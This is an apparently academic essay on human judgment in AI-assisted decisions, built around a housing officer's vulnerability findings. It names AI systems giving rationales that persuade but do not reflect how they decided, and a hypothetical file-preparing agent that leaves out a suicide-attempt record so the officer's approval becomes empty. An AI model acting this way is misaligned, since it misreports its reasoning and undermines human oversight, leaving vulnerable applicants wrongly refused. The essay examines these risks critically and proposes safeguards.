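Sometimes nobody could weigh the reasons, however patient they were. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take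 more than six months. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Mathematicians can still judge that the theorem is true. They can read the short statement that the computer checked and confirm that it matches the Riemann hypothesis. They can also examine the checking program and run it themselves. These are judgments about evidence, and a mathematician who found a mistake in the formal statement would withdraw the conclusion. But someone who knows only that the proof passed has not judged the argument, and may have no idea why the theorem is true.

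Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, would accept consistently assessing a source's reliability as a rational second best to understanding the basis of a claim, but holds that only understanding produces knowledge in the full sense. That seems too strict for a theorem with a checked proof. Hila also argued that language models only pass on information whose basis people have already established. The Riemann proof has since contradicted this, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

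A shorter version of the proof followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it. This version has 76,000 lines and would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. Mathematicians may come to understand the proof, which would give them something certification alone did not, but they would not need that understanding to be confident that the theorem is true.

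The housing officer cannot defer in the same way. The mathematicians don't have to trust Claude, because the checker tests the proof itself, so Claude's errors about other things don't matter. No program can check whether "not vulnerable" follows from this man's circumstances, partly because nobody has stated the legal test precisely enough. An officer who defers has to rely on the tool's record with other applicants, and a tool that is right about 900 applicants in 1,000 may still be wrong about this one.

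## Environment: time, authority, feedback and skill

An officer may know how the tool fails and intend to weigh its answer against the doctor's letter, but still be unable to judge because of working conditions. The officer may have no time to read the letter, or a manager may treat every disagreement with the software as a mistake. The officer may also have decided cases for ten years without learning which findings were right. In that case, more time would make the officer's guesses more careful, but they would still be guesses.

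### When experience can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman, who co-wrote *Noise*, spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions are often right, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. The two expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they reported in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, that they mostly agreed.

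They describe skilled intuition as recognition. Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found that the nurses were responding to real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

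People can develop this kind of recognition only if the environment contains regular cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what happens next, and they have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick babies provide such cues, but share prices don't, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. The cues don't have to predict outcomes with certainty. People can become skilled at poker, for example, even though skilled players still lose some hands.

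People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands in between, and so infected the patients he had picked. When they fell ill, his hunches seemed to be right. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

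Confidence does not make up for failing to meet the two conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Results from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. People can also be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud.

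The housing officer's expertise is probably uneven in the same way. An officer who suspects during an interview that someone is seriously ill may soon get a doctor's letter that confirms it or doesn't. But refusals were a wicked environment even before the council bought any software. Nobody reports back on how well a refused applicant coped on the street, and the main feedback comes from people who challenge their refusals. If an applicant is too depressed to do that, the refusal will look correct.

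Where cues are weak, Kahneman and Klein expect a formula to do better than a person, because it uses the cues consistently. But they also say that building a good formula requires a reliable, measurable outcome to predict. Vulnerability doesn't have one. The officer and the tool may both have lacked the feedback needed to become good at answering the central question about this applicant.

### When the tool answers first

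When a tool gives the first answer, officers lose some of the feedback they used to get. An officer who reads the file and privately concludes "not vulnerable" can learn from a later review that finds the opposite. But if they only agreed with the tool, they learn only that the tool was wrong, because they made no prediction of their own.

The officer could still learn when to distrust the tool, but that requires examples of its mistakes. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and the council eventually discovers the right answer in 5% of cases, chosen at random. Over 1,000 files, the officer will learn of roughly five mistakes. If the tool's accuracy improves to 99%, the officer will learn of roughly one mistake in every 2,000 files. The more accurate tool is better for applicants, but it gives officers very little practice at spotting its mistakes.

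Some councils might make this worse if managers praise officers who agree with the tool. Those officers get quick, clear feedback about agreement, and may mistake it for feedback about the applicants.

Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, in case conditions change. They warn that this is difficult because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. They call this tendency automation bias, though researchers usually use the term for its result, when people follow an automated recommendation even though other available evidence shows it is wrong.

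The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets showed the opposite of automation bias, sticking to their own wrong answers when the AI was right, but they had answered before they saw the AI's advice. Two experiments on time pressure in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggest why the order matters. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, participants gave their own answer first, and those with more time were more willing to change it to the AI's. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed closer to whichever answer came first. Automation bias may therefore depend partly on how an office arranges its work, and an office that shows the tool's label first and allows little time encourages it.

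### GPT-4 as an adviser

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how AI recommendations affected people screening real applications. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, had received 531 proposals for a competition on fair access to health care. The researchers picked 48 at random and had 72 experts and 156 students screen them. Each screener passed or failed between 10 and 30 proposals, with a timer counting down two and a half minutes for each.

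Screeners worked without AI for some proposals. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, with or without a written rationale. They could always read the whole application. Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether the applicants had at least built a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

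Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation, including when they couldn't see it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | About 80% | About 80% |
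| Fail on a criterion of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The written rationales raised agreement by a further 12 points on matters of opinion but made no significant difference on factual criteria. This may be because a screener can look in the application for a prototype but can't check GPT-4's claim that a proposal is weak in the same way. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generated the rationales in the same way as the recommendations, so they were plausible arguments, not a record of how it reached those recommendations. Experts were as easily influenced as students.

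Greater strictness may have been appropriate, because the organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the proposals and screeners without AI passed 68% of them. But outside judges' ratings showed that screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better proposals than either unaided screeners or those who also saw a rationale. Adding rationales therefore increased agreement without improving the choices.

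The researchers also counted mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely people looked. Among screeners given rationales, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it failed a proposal on factual grounds. Looking closely may protect people from deferring too readily, or people who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support.

Whether someone is vulnerable is closer to a matter of opinion than to a question about prototypes, so a housing officer who gets a fluent paragraph with the label is most like the screeners in the bottom right of the table. Many of those screeners may still have used their own judgment, since people can judge an argument and be persuaded by it. But checking an argument takes longer than finding it convincing, which matters when there is a time limit.

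### What people and AI achieve together

Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments, any one of which may be unusual. They measure differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group does better than about 69% of the other group.

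*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. Its October 2026 results can be compared with the same researchers' published 2024 results, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
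| Human with AI, compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People do better with AI than without it, but on average the combination does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. For 2026, the comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of the effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Without the most unusual experiments, the effect shrinks to −0.20, which is still a loss. The newer results give no sign that the loss is disappearing, although earlier evidence had given some reason to expect it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

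Whether combining a human with an AI improves performance depends on which was better alone. Margondai and colleagues report that in the 2024 analysis, combinations outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better party in decision tasks and better in creative tasks, such as writing. In the 2026 analysis, AI was well ahead of people in decision tasks and about level with them in creative ones. People making decisions therefore have a lot to gain from AI help, but they can also make the AI's decisions much worse.

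Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. This is compatible with the MIT Solve result, because a rationale that makes people agree with the AI more often will usually raise their scores if the AI is better than they are. Combinations did better on both comparisons when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. These patterns across very different experiments don't show what caused the gains.

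A council could have the officer find out who looks after the applicant and use the tool to combine the evidence. On the accuracy view, that might be the best arrangement available. But the officer would then be supplying facts for a conclusion that no person had reached.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Experiments usually give people at least a couple of minutes to decide. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica on PXDX, a system that the American health insurer Cigna had used for over a decade. According to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), an algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna didn't consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches.

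Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused to pay 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets reported by ProPublica. That adds up to 100 hours of work, whereas two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, as quoted in the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

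Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It later welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct what it called "mischaracterizations".

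A better defence might be that nobody needs to read a patient's file to see that a code isn't on a list, and that the people who drew up the list had presumably judged which tests suit which illnesses. This fairly describes where the judgment took place, but it means the doctors' signatures added none. Many US states require an insurer's medical directors to review patients' files, presumably because some patients have a good reason for an unusual test, which a doctor can't discover in 1.2 seconds.

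The doctors also had little chance of learning from their mistakes. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill, typically a few hundred dollars, rather than appeal. A refusal that nobody contests looks correct from inside the company, as it does in the housing office. The system matched codes, so a more capable AI wouldn't have given the doctors any more time.

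### The risk of disagreeing

An officer with enough time may still lack the authority to act on a conclusion. Legal tests of human involvement already include whether the reviewer can change the result, but people who formally have that power may be afraid to use it.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, imagines an expert who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong, and has to defend the choice. The expert could decide it is less risky "to simply agree with the AI".

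Suppose the housing officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the tool is wrong about this man. If the officer overrules it, there is a 30% chance of having to explain a mistake that following the tool would have avoided. Agreeing would probably be a mistake, but one the whole office would have made. If the council investigates only disagreements, a cautious officer will agree with the tool however strong the evidence against it, and the man will be harmed when the tool is wrong.

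Emergency doctors have to make decisions quickly. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians from six American health organisations limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 written cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions when a simulated AI gave them a summary of the case and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions, but it also wasn't significantly worse than a summary with a recommendation.

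Some clinicians liked having the recommendations as a check on their own decisions, while others found the advice too crude and thought it could bias them. Mastrianni and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which some intensive care and emergency doctors preferred summaries to risk scores that might challenge their authority. They conclude that hospitals adopting such tools need clear policies on who is responsible and liable for the decisions. Without such policies, doctors have to guess how they will be judged for disagreeing with the tool.

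A housing council could cheaply reduce officers' fear of disagreeing with an AI tool by asking them to record a reason whether they accept or reject its recommendation. An officer who followed a wrong recommendation would then have to explain that decision too.

### Skill that people stop using

An officer who never has to reach a conclusion alone may become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

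Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

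The fall is large, but AI may not have caused it. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors who averaged over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

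A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no real change between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, the share stayed between 26% and 29% throughout. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

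Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may last only until the AI is removed. That would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and other research is consistent with this. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The evidence for lasting loss is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

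Even a temporary lapse matters if it happens while the tool is in use, because that is when the officer is supposed to catch its mistakes. In the worked example about weighing, an officer who was right 75% of the time and disagreed with the tool put the man's chance of being vulnerable at 25%, which was enough to accept him. If the officer has stopped reading closely and is right only 60% of the time, the odds for the tool become 9 to 1.5, and the chance that the man is vulnerable falls to about 14%. This is below the one-in-six threshold, so even an officer who weighs all the evidence perfectly, including their own opinion, will now refuse him.

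### No judgment or a bad one

Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) argue in *Environmental epistemology* that environments can be good or bad places for forming beliefs, and that this isn't just a matter of how well particular people in them reason. They compare a bad environment to a house without a bathroom, which is a bad house whoever lives there. A housing office that gives its staff no time or feedback is bad in this way, even if an exceptional officer still reaches good findings there.

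Officers in a bad office can still make judgments. An officer with no feedback and fading skill can read the file, consider whether the man is vulnerable and reach a conclusion that would have been different if the man's illness had been worse. The council has little reason to rely on that judgment. But if judgment required good feedback, it would be hard to say that anyone had ever judged vulnerability, since the feedback was always poor.

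Lack of time can prevent judgment altogether. Officers who have 1.2 seconds per file cannot read the doctor's letter, so nothing in it can affect what they conclude, however conscientious they are. Judgment requires enough time for the person deciding to take in the facts that ought to change the answer, and no exact number of seconds fits every case. An experienced nurse might take in those facts at a glance, but a housing officer could not do the same with a three-page letter.

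Lack of authority may not prevent judgment at first. An officer who signs the refusal out of fear may still have judged that the man is vulnerable. But officers who know that their conclusions will make no difference have little reason to keep reaching them. After a few months, the fearful officer may stop asking whether the tool is right.

These distinctions matter less on the accuracy view, where a bad environment is a problem only because of the mistakes it causes. They matter to the applicant because the remedies differ. An applicant whose case the officer judged badly needs someone better placed to look at it again, while an applicant whose case nobody judged still needs someone to look at it for the first time.

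### Two minutes per file

Suppose the housing officer has two minutes for each file, slightly less than the screeners at MIT Solve. At 240 words a minute, the officer can read 480 words. That may be enough for the doctor's letter and a few lines of the interview notes, but it leaves no time to telephone the doctor.

An officer who spends the two minutes reading the letter can still judge the case. A report of a recent suicide attempt would stand out, and the officer would presumably reconsider. But the judgment would rest on very little information, and the council might have trouble showing that it had made reasonable inquiries. An officer who spends the time reading the tool's explanation may feel just as well informed, but would miss anything the explanation left out.

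The council could therefore show the letter before the label. If people in a hurry stay close to their first answer, it is better for that answer to come from the letter. Showing the letter first could slow the work down, however. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when they saw the AI's recommendation before answering.

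The council could also divide the officers' time differently. In its imaginary test, the tool returned "not vulnerable" for 860 applicants, whose cases would take 1,720 minutes to review at two minutes each. Of these applicants, 260 reported a mental illness, including 65 of the 80 whom the tool had wrongly labelled. If the officers spent only 30 seconds on each of the other 600, they would have nearly five and a half minutes for each of the 260. They would probably catch more of the tool's mistakes that way, and the man with depression would benefit. But a man with a bad back would get only 30 seconds, which is hardly enough to find the doctor's letter.

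## Criteria: whose standards the recommendation applies

An officer given five minutes for the man with depression could spend all five checking the tool's work against the wrong standard. Every recommendation applies some standard, because a proposal to refuse someone depends on an idea of what justifies refusal. In a points scheme, the standard is the rubric, and in a predictive score it is the target, the outcome that developers trained the tool to predict. With a language model, the prompt supplies part of the standard and the model's training supplies the rest. If the council's prompt asked only whether the applicant was "vulnerable", the model might use the everyday meaning of the word instead of the legal one.

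A careful officer can miss that a tool used the wrong standard. The officer may confirm that the tool had the right letter, that the diagnosis and dates are correct, and that a second run gives the same result, but these checks only test how well the tool applied its standard.

### The wrong comparison

The Supreme Court changed the legal test of vulnerability in *Hotak v Southwark* in 2015. Under *Pereira*, a 1998 Court of Appeal case, councils had asked whether an applicant would suffer more than the ordinary homeless person. An officer must now ask whether the applicant would be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person would be if made homeless.

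Suppose the supplier trained the council's tool on twenty years of findings, most of them from before 2015. The tool then predicts what earlier officers would have found, which can differ from what the law now requires. Imagine that an ordinary person who became homeless would have a 5% chance of serious harm, while people who are already homeless have a 20% chance on average because many are ill. The tool estimated this man's chance at 20%. Most officers before 2015 would have refused him because he is no worse off than the typical homeless person. But he is four times as likely to come to harm as the ordinary person, which gives him a strong case under the current test, even though the law sets no percentages. A tool that correctly predicts the old finding of "not vulnerable" would therefore probably give the wrong finding today.

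The council might not discover this by checking the tool's results against other past findings. The tool will do well, because officers reached those findings under the old test too. A panel that reassessed the files under the current test would expose the problem. The duty to inquire, as Huq interprets it, could require such a check.

Removing the old findings would not be enough. Suppose the supplier uses only findings made since 2015, in which officers disagreed about moderate depression, refusing 60 of every 100 such applicants and accepting 40. If the tool returns the most common finding for people with the same recorded facts, it will refuse all 100. That corrects 40 mistakes if the stricter officers were right, but adds 40 wrongful refusals to the existing 60 if they were too strict. The supplier could avoid copying officers by having the tool predict a later event, such as hospital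 admission, but somebody would then have to decide that being vulnerable means being likely to go to hospital.

### Similar ratings from different criteria

A tool that agrees with experts may not be using their standard. To investigate this, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six language models the text of 2,286 news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the word. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses factors such as editorial standards, correction policies and openness about ownership.

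The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35% unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model may label legitimate conservative journalism as unreliable because it uses some of the same words.

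Two of the models did nearly as well without seeing the homepage. Loru and colleagues used the F1 score, which counts both false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for perfect performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the web address and 0.86 with the full page, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models may have relied largely on what they had learned about each site's reputation. People also judge well-known newspapers by reputation, often sensibly. But an officer who predicted findings from applicants' names and addresses would hardly be applying the legal test, even if the predictions were usually right.

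In another part of Sapienza University of Rome's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, people and models followed the same procedure, choosing criteria from a fixed list, retrieving content from the site and justifying their ratings. People gave priority to rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while models gave priority to structural features and to words associated with reputation or ideology.

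Loru and colleagues interpret this as a shift from applying standards to approximating them with patterns. The evidence is indirect, because the criteria and keywords a model reports may not be what produced its rating. The people's criteria weren't obviously better, since judging a site by its emotional tone seems less sensible than checking whether it corrects its mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), two models chose their own criteria for 71 sites and most often assessed transparency, which also matters to NewsGuard.

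The borderline sites are the most relevant to the housing case. Another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates sites as high, medium or low in credibility. The models' ratings often matched its ratings for more than 90% of the high and low sites. But GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the medium sites unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini divided them more evenly. So a council's officers and its tool could reach the same decision in nearly all the clear cases, and the council could still not know what standard the tool applied to a man with moderate depression.

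### Applying a criterion and choosing it

Hill separates four functions, and this separation shows a step that an officer may skip when checking the tool's work. The table applies the four functions to the housing case.

| Function | What it settles about the applicant | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How likely he is to come to serious harm | The tool |
| Evaluation | Whether that likelihood passes the cut-off | The tool |
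| Organisational judgement | Whether the cut-off and the comparison are right, what else matters, and what to conclude | The officer, or nobody |
| Authorisation | Whether the grounds are good enough to send the refusal | The officer |

An officer who confirms that the man's score is below the cut-off has repeated the evaluation. By signing, the officer then authorises the refusal, although nobody has considered whether the cut-off or the comparison was right. One person could perform several of these functions, and Hill points out that a policy can authorise decisions in advance. If the council let software send a refusal to anyone whose score fell below a threshold, the person who set that threshold would also have determined which applicants an officer ever considered.

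Adding more machine checks would not supply the missing step. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors overlapped. If all nine models compared the applicant with other homeless people, their agreement would not be evidence that this was the right comparison.

Machine evaluation can also affect what people look for. When files arrive with scores attached, officers may concentrate on whatever the scores measure and overlook other facts, though the scores could also draw their attention to unusual cases. Hill says researchers need to test which effect is stronger. He allows that automated systems may set or adapt some of the criteria.

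### A standard that nobody chose

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) describes a firm that trains a hiring system on its own records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". The system ranks the applicants, and a recruiter, who can override the ranking, decides which of them to advance. The firm can show that she made the decision. But her idea of a good applicant came from old data and a target she never examined, and nobody at the firm had considered whether it was right for this job. Walton writes that she had control, but that it is much less clear that she exercised judgment.

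Walton calls what went unexamined the "evaluative frame", which includes the aim of the decision and the standards for a good result. He argues that people can control a decision, and answer for it afterwards, without having judged its frame. Many people, including the supplier, the manager who bought the system and the recruiter, may be connected to the decision closely enough to take the blame. Walton finds an "answerability gap" if none of them made the judgment they would be answering for.

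He contrasts this with a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that somebody involved understand what it does. Walton thinks the hiring system could meet both conditions. A defender of the account could object that a system with a biased idea of merit isn't responding to the relevant reasons. Walton answers that this objection presupposes a better idea of merit, which somebody would have had to choose.

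To close the gap, Walton requires "authorship", which means that somebody exercises judgment, and can answer for it, at five points:

- the ends the system serves
- the standards its outputs must meet
- the checking of those outputs
- the acceptance of an output into action
- the final form of the result

People can settle the goals and standards once, perhaps years earlier and far from the person using the AI, but somebody has to check and answer for every decision. For example, a doctor who uses AI to draft a patient's notes relies on standards her profession set, but she checks the draft against what happened during the visit, signs it and answers for it.

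A standard isn't correct just because someone chose it. A commander may deliberately choose an unlawful aim, and a support team may sort requests by a good definition of urgency that no one on the team ever considered. Walton is concerned with who has to answer for the result. When nobody has chosen the frame, he expects the blame to fall on the most junior person near the decision, because that person is the easiest to replace. In the housing office, this would be the officer, who didn't buy the tool or choose its target.

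### Applying standards that other people set

People often apply standards they did not choose. A football referee can judge whether a player was offside without ever having wondered whether the offside rule is sensible. The housing officer isn't allowed to choose the test of vulnerability, because Parliament and the Supreme Court have set it.

Walton argues that an inherited standard can become someone's own if they confront it as a choice and can be asked to defend or change it. This is his reply to the objection that the recruiter's own idea of merit would also have come from somewhere, such as her upbringing or culture. Another objection is that many institutions failed his test long before AI. He agrees, but adds that with AI the failure takes less effort and is harder to notice.

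He also distinguishes adopting a standard from buying a product that contains one. The doctor adopted her profession's standards when she joined a practice that holds her to them. The hiring firm bought a tool with a built-in definition of merit, but nobody adopted that definition as the firm's own. By the same reasoning, the housing officer adopted the *Hotak* test by learning the law and taking the job, but nobody there adopted "whatever earlier officers would have found" as the council's standard.

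The distinction may be less useful in practice. Suppose a council committee read the supplier's description of the target, discussed it for ten minutes and approved it. That might count as adoption, but the man would still get a refusal based on the old test. The council needs a lawful standard as well as somebody to take responsibility for it.

Walton rejects Zeiser's proposal that decision-makers should be in a position to endorse the values a system presupposes. He thinks being ready to endorse a standard isn't enough, because someone must at some point have faced the choice and made it. This condition is plausible for blaming people fairly, but it doesn't seem necessary for judging. The referee could judge an offside even if the rule had grown up by custom, without anyone choosing it.

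A more modest requirement is that the officer know which standard the decision calls for and use it to reach the conclusion. Smith wanted more, since he held judges answerable for their categories as well as their conclusions. An officer who compares the man with an ordinary person who became homeless meets the modest requirement, whatever target the supplier chose. If the officer instead carefully confirms that the man is no worse off than other homeless people, the officer has made a judgment, but not about whether the man is vulnerable under the current law.

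An adapted version of the counterfactual test for endorsement can tell these officers apart. In this version, the file and the recommendation stay the same, but the council announces that the tool has been comparing applicants with the wrong people. An officer who had applied the *Hotak* test independently could stand by the finding, but one who had only checked the tool's reasoning would have to start again.

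### When the existing standard runs out

The officer can't simply apply a standard that doesn't settle the case. In the abstract of *On (Human) Adjudication*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr identify three kinds of legal case in which this happens.

- *Novelty*: social or technological change produces facts that the law did not anticipate. In 2020, for example, an officer considering an applicant with long Covid would have had no earlier findings on the condition to follow.
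- *Imprecision*: the facts are settled, but it is unclear on which side of the legal line they fall. Two officers might agree exactly how ill the man is and disagree about whether he is "significantly" more vulnerable.
- *Incommensurability*: the case requires a choice between interests with no common measure, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish and somebody's privacy.

Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can decide a case only if somebody has already fixed the values for weighing the evidence. In a hard case, fixing those values is part of the court's job. They say this limit will remain however capable AI becomes. They would still use AI in routine matters and to reduce bias and noise, but leave the final judgment in hard cases to people.

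Their claim about what AI can do seems too strong. A language model can propose a standard for a new kind of case, compare it with alternatives and defend it. A better reason for people to keep such choices may be that choosing between competing interests requires authority as well as a good argument. That reason also limits housing officers, whose own values don't override what Parliament and the courts have decided.

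Alston and Lehr also say that AI would move the political choice in hard cases to the people who design and govern the system, rather than remove politics from those cases. This is more convincing, as the word "significantly" shows. One officer's strict reading affects that officer's applicants, and a colleague may read the word differently. If the council gives every file to one model that consistently treats moderate depression as insufficient, that interpretation becomes the council's policy, possibly without officers, councillors or judges discussing it.

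### Evidence that never reaches the officer

An AI system can also apply a standard by selecting what goes into the file before the officer opens it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines AI agents that gather and interpret information for the military. These agents are language models connected to other software, and they plan their own steps towards a goal. The "kill chain" is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

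In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which one. The agent might notice that three cameras have picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes. It can decide which sensors to use, which conflicting reports to trust and when to consult a person. It can also divide the commander's instruction into smaller goals and change them as the situation develops. Davidovic argues that a person who later approves a target is reasoning about facts the agent selected, and that this isn't human judgment in any substantive sense.

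The argument relies on a minimum requirement that human judgment be part of the explanation of what happened. Davidovic compares the person approving the target to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person. A police officer told the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the right type of gun, but left out a video that supports an alibi. The officer's omission is the main explanation for the charge, even though the prosecutor made the formal decision.

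Something similar could happen if an agent prepared the homelessness file. Suppose the council tells it to include everything "relevant to vulnerability", and it omits a hospital record of a recent suicide attempt because such records seldom changed earlier findings. The housing officer reads the whole file, applies the *Hotak* test and refuses the man. The officer would have reached a different conclusion if the file had mentioned the suicide attempt, but the agent interpreted "relevant" in a way that excluded it.

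The prosecutor example doesn't fully support Davidovic's conclusion, because the prosecutor, like the housing officer, did judge the evidence she had. Officials had the same problem before AI whenever an assistant prepared a misleading file. The final approval matters less as more of the outcome depends on what a person or system selected earlier. If the agent has in effect settled on refusal and shows the officer only evidence that supports it, the approval becomes empty, because even a careful reading would almost always lead to refusal.

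Davidovic thinks a ban on such military agents is unrealistic and warns that insisting on a nominal human role distracts people from better safeguards. One proposed safeguard is to keep parts of the system free from interpretation by a language model. A council could do this with a simple program that puts every medical document in the file, whether or not the agent classifies it as relevant.

### Judgment at the design stage

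If people can't examine every recommendation, they might exercise their judgment when they design the system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that AI systems that serve people always need human judgment to authorise and revise their purposes and standards. Software can do the routine checking and carry out the decisions once people have validated it.

Li and colleagues use "anchor" for a point at which information or authority from outside enters the system. A system's own records sometimes can't show whether it is still serving its goal. They compare this to checking a reference in a research paper. The entry looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so the checker has to search the literature.

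The *Hotak* ruling would have created this problem for any housing tool already in use. Applicants in the month after the ruling were presumably much like those in the month before, but the correct finding had changed for some of them. Li and colleagues point out that monitoring a system's inputs cannot reveal such a change. Someone who knew about the ruling would have had to tell the supplier or change the tool.

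Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but objects that judgment at the design stage can be too remote from the outcome. If an agent sets its own smaller goals and changes them as it goes, the intentions of its developers and user may not explain a particular result. The objection is weaker for a points scheme, because anyone can trace a refusal to the weights the designers chose.

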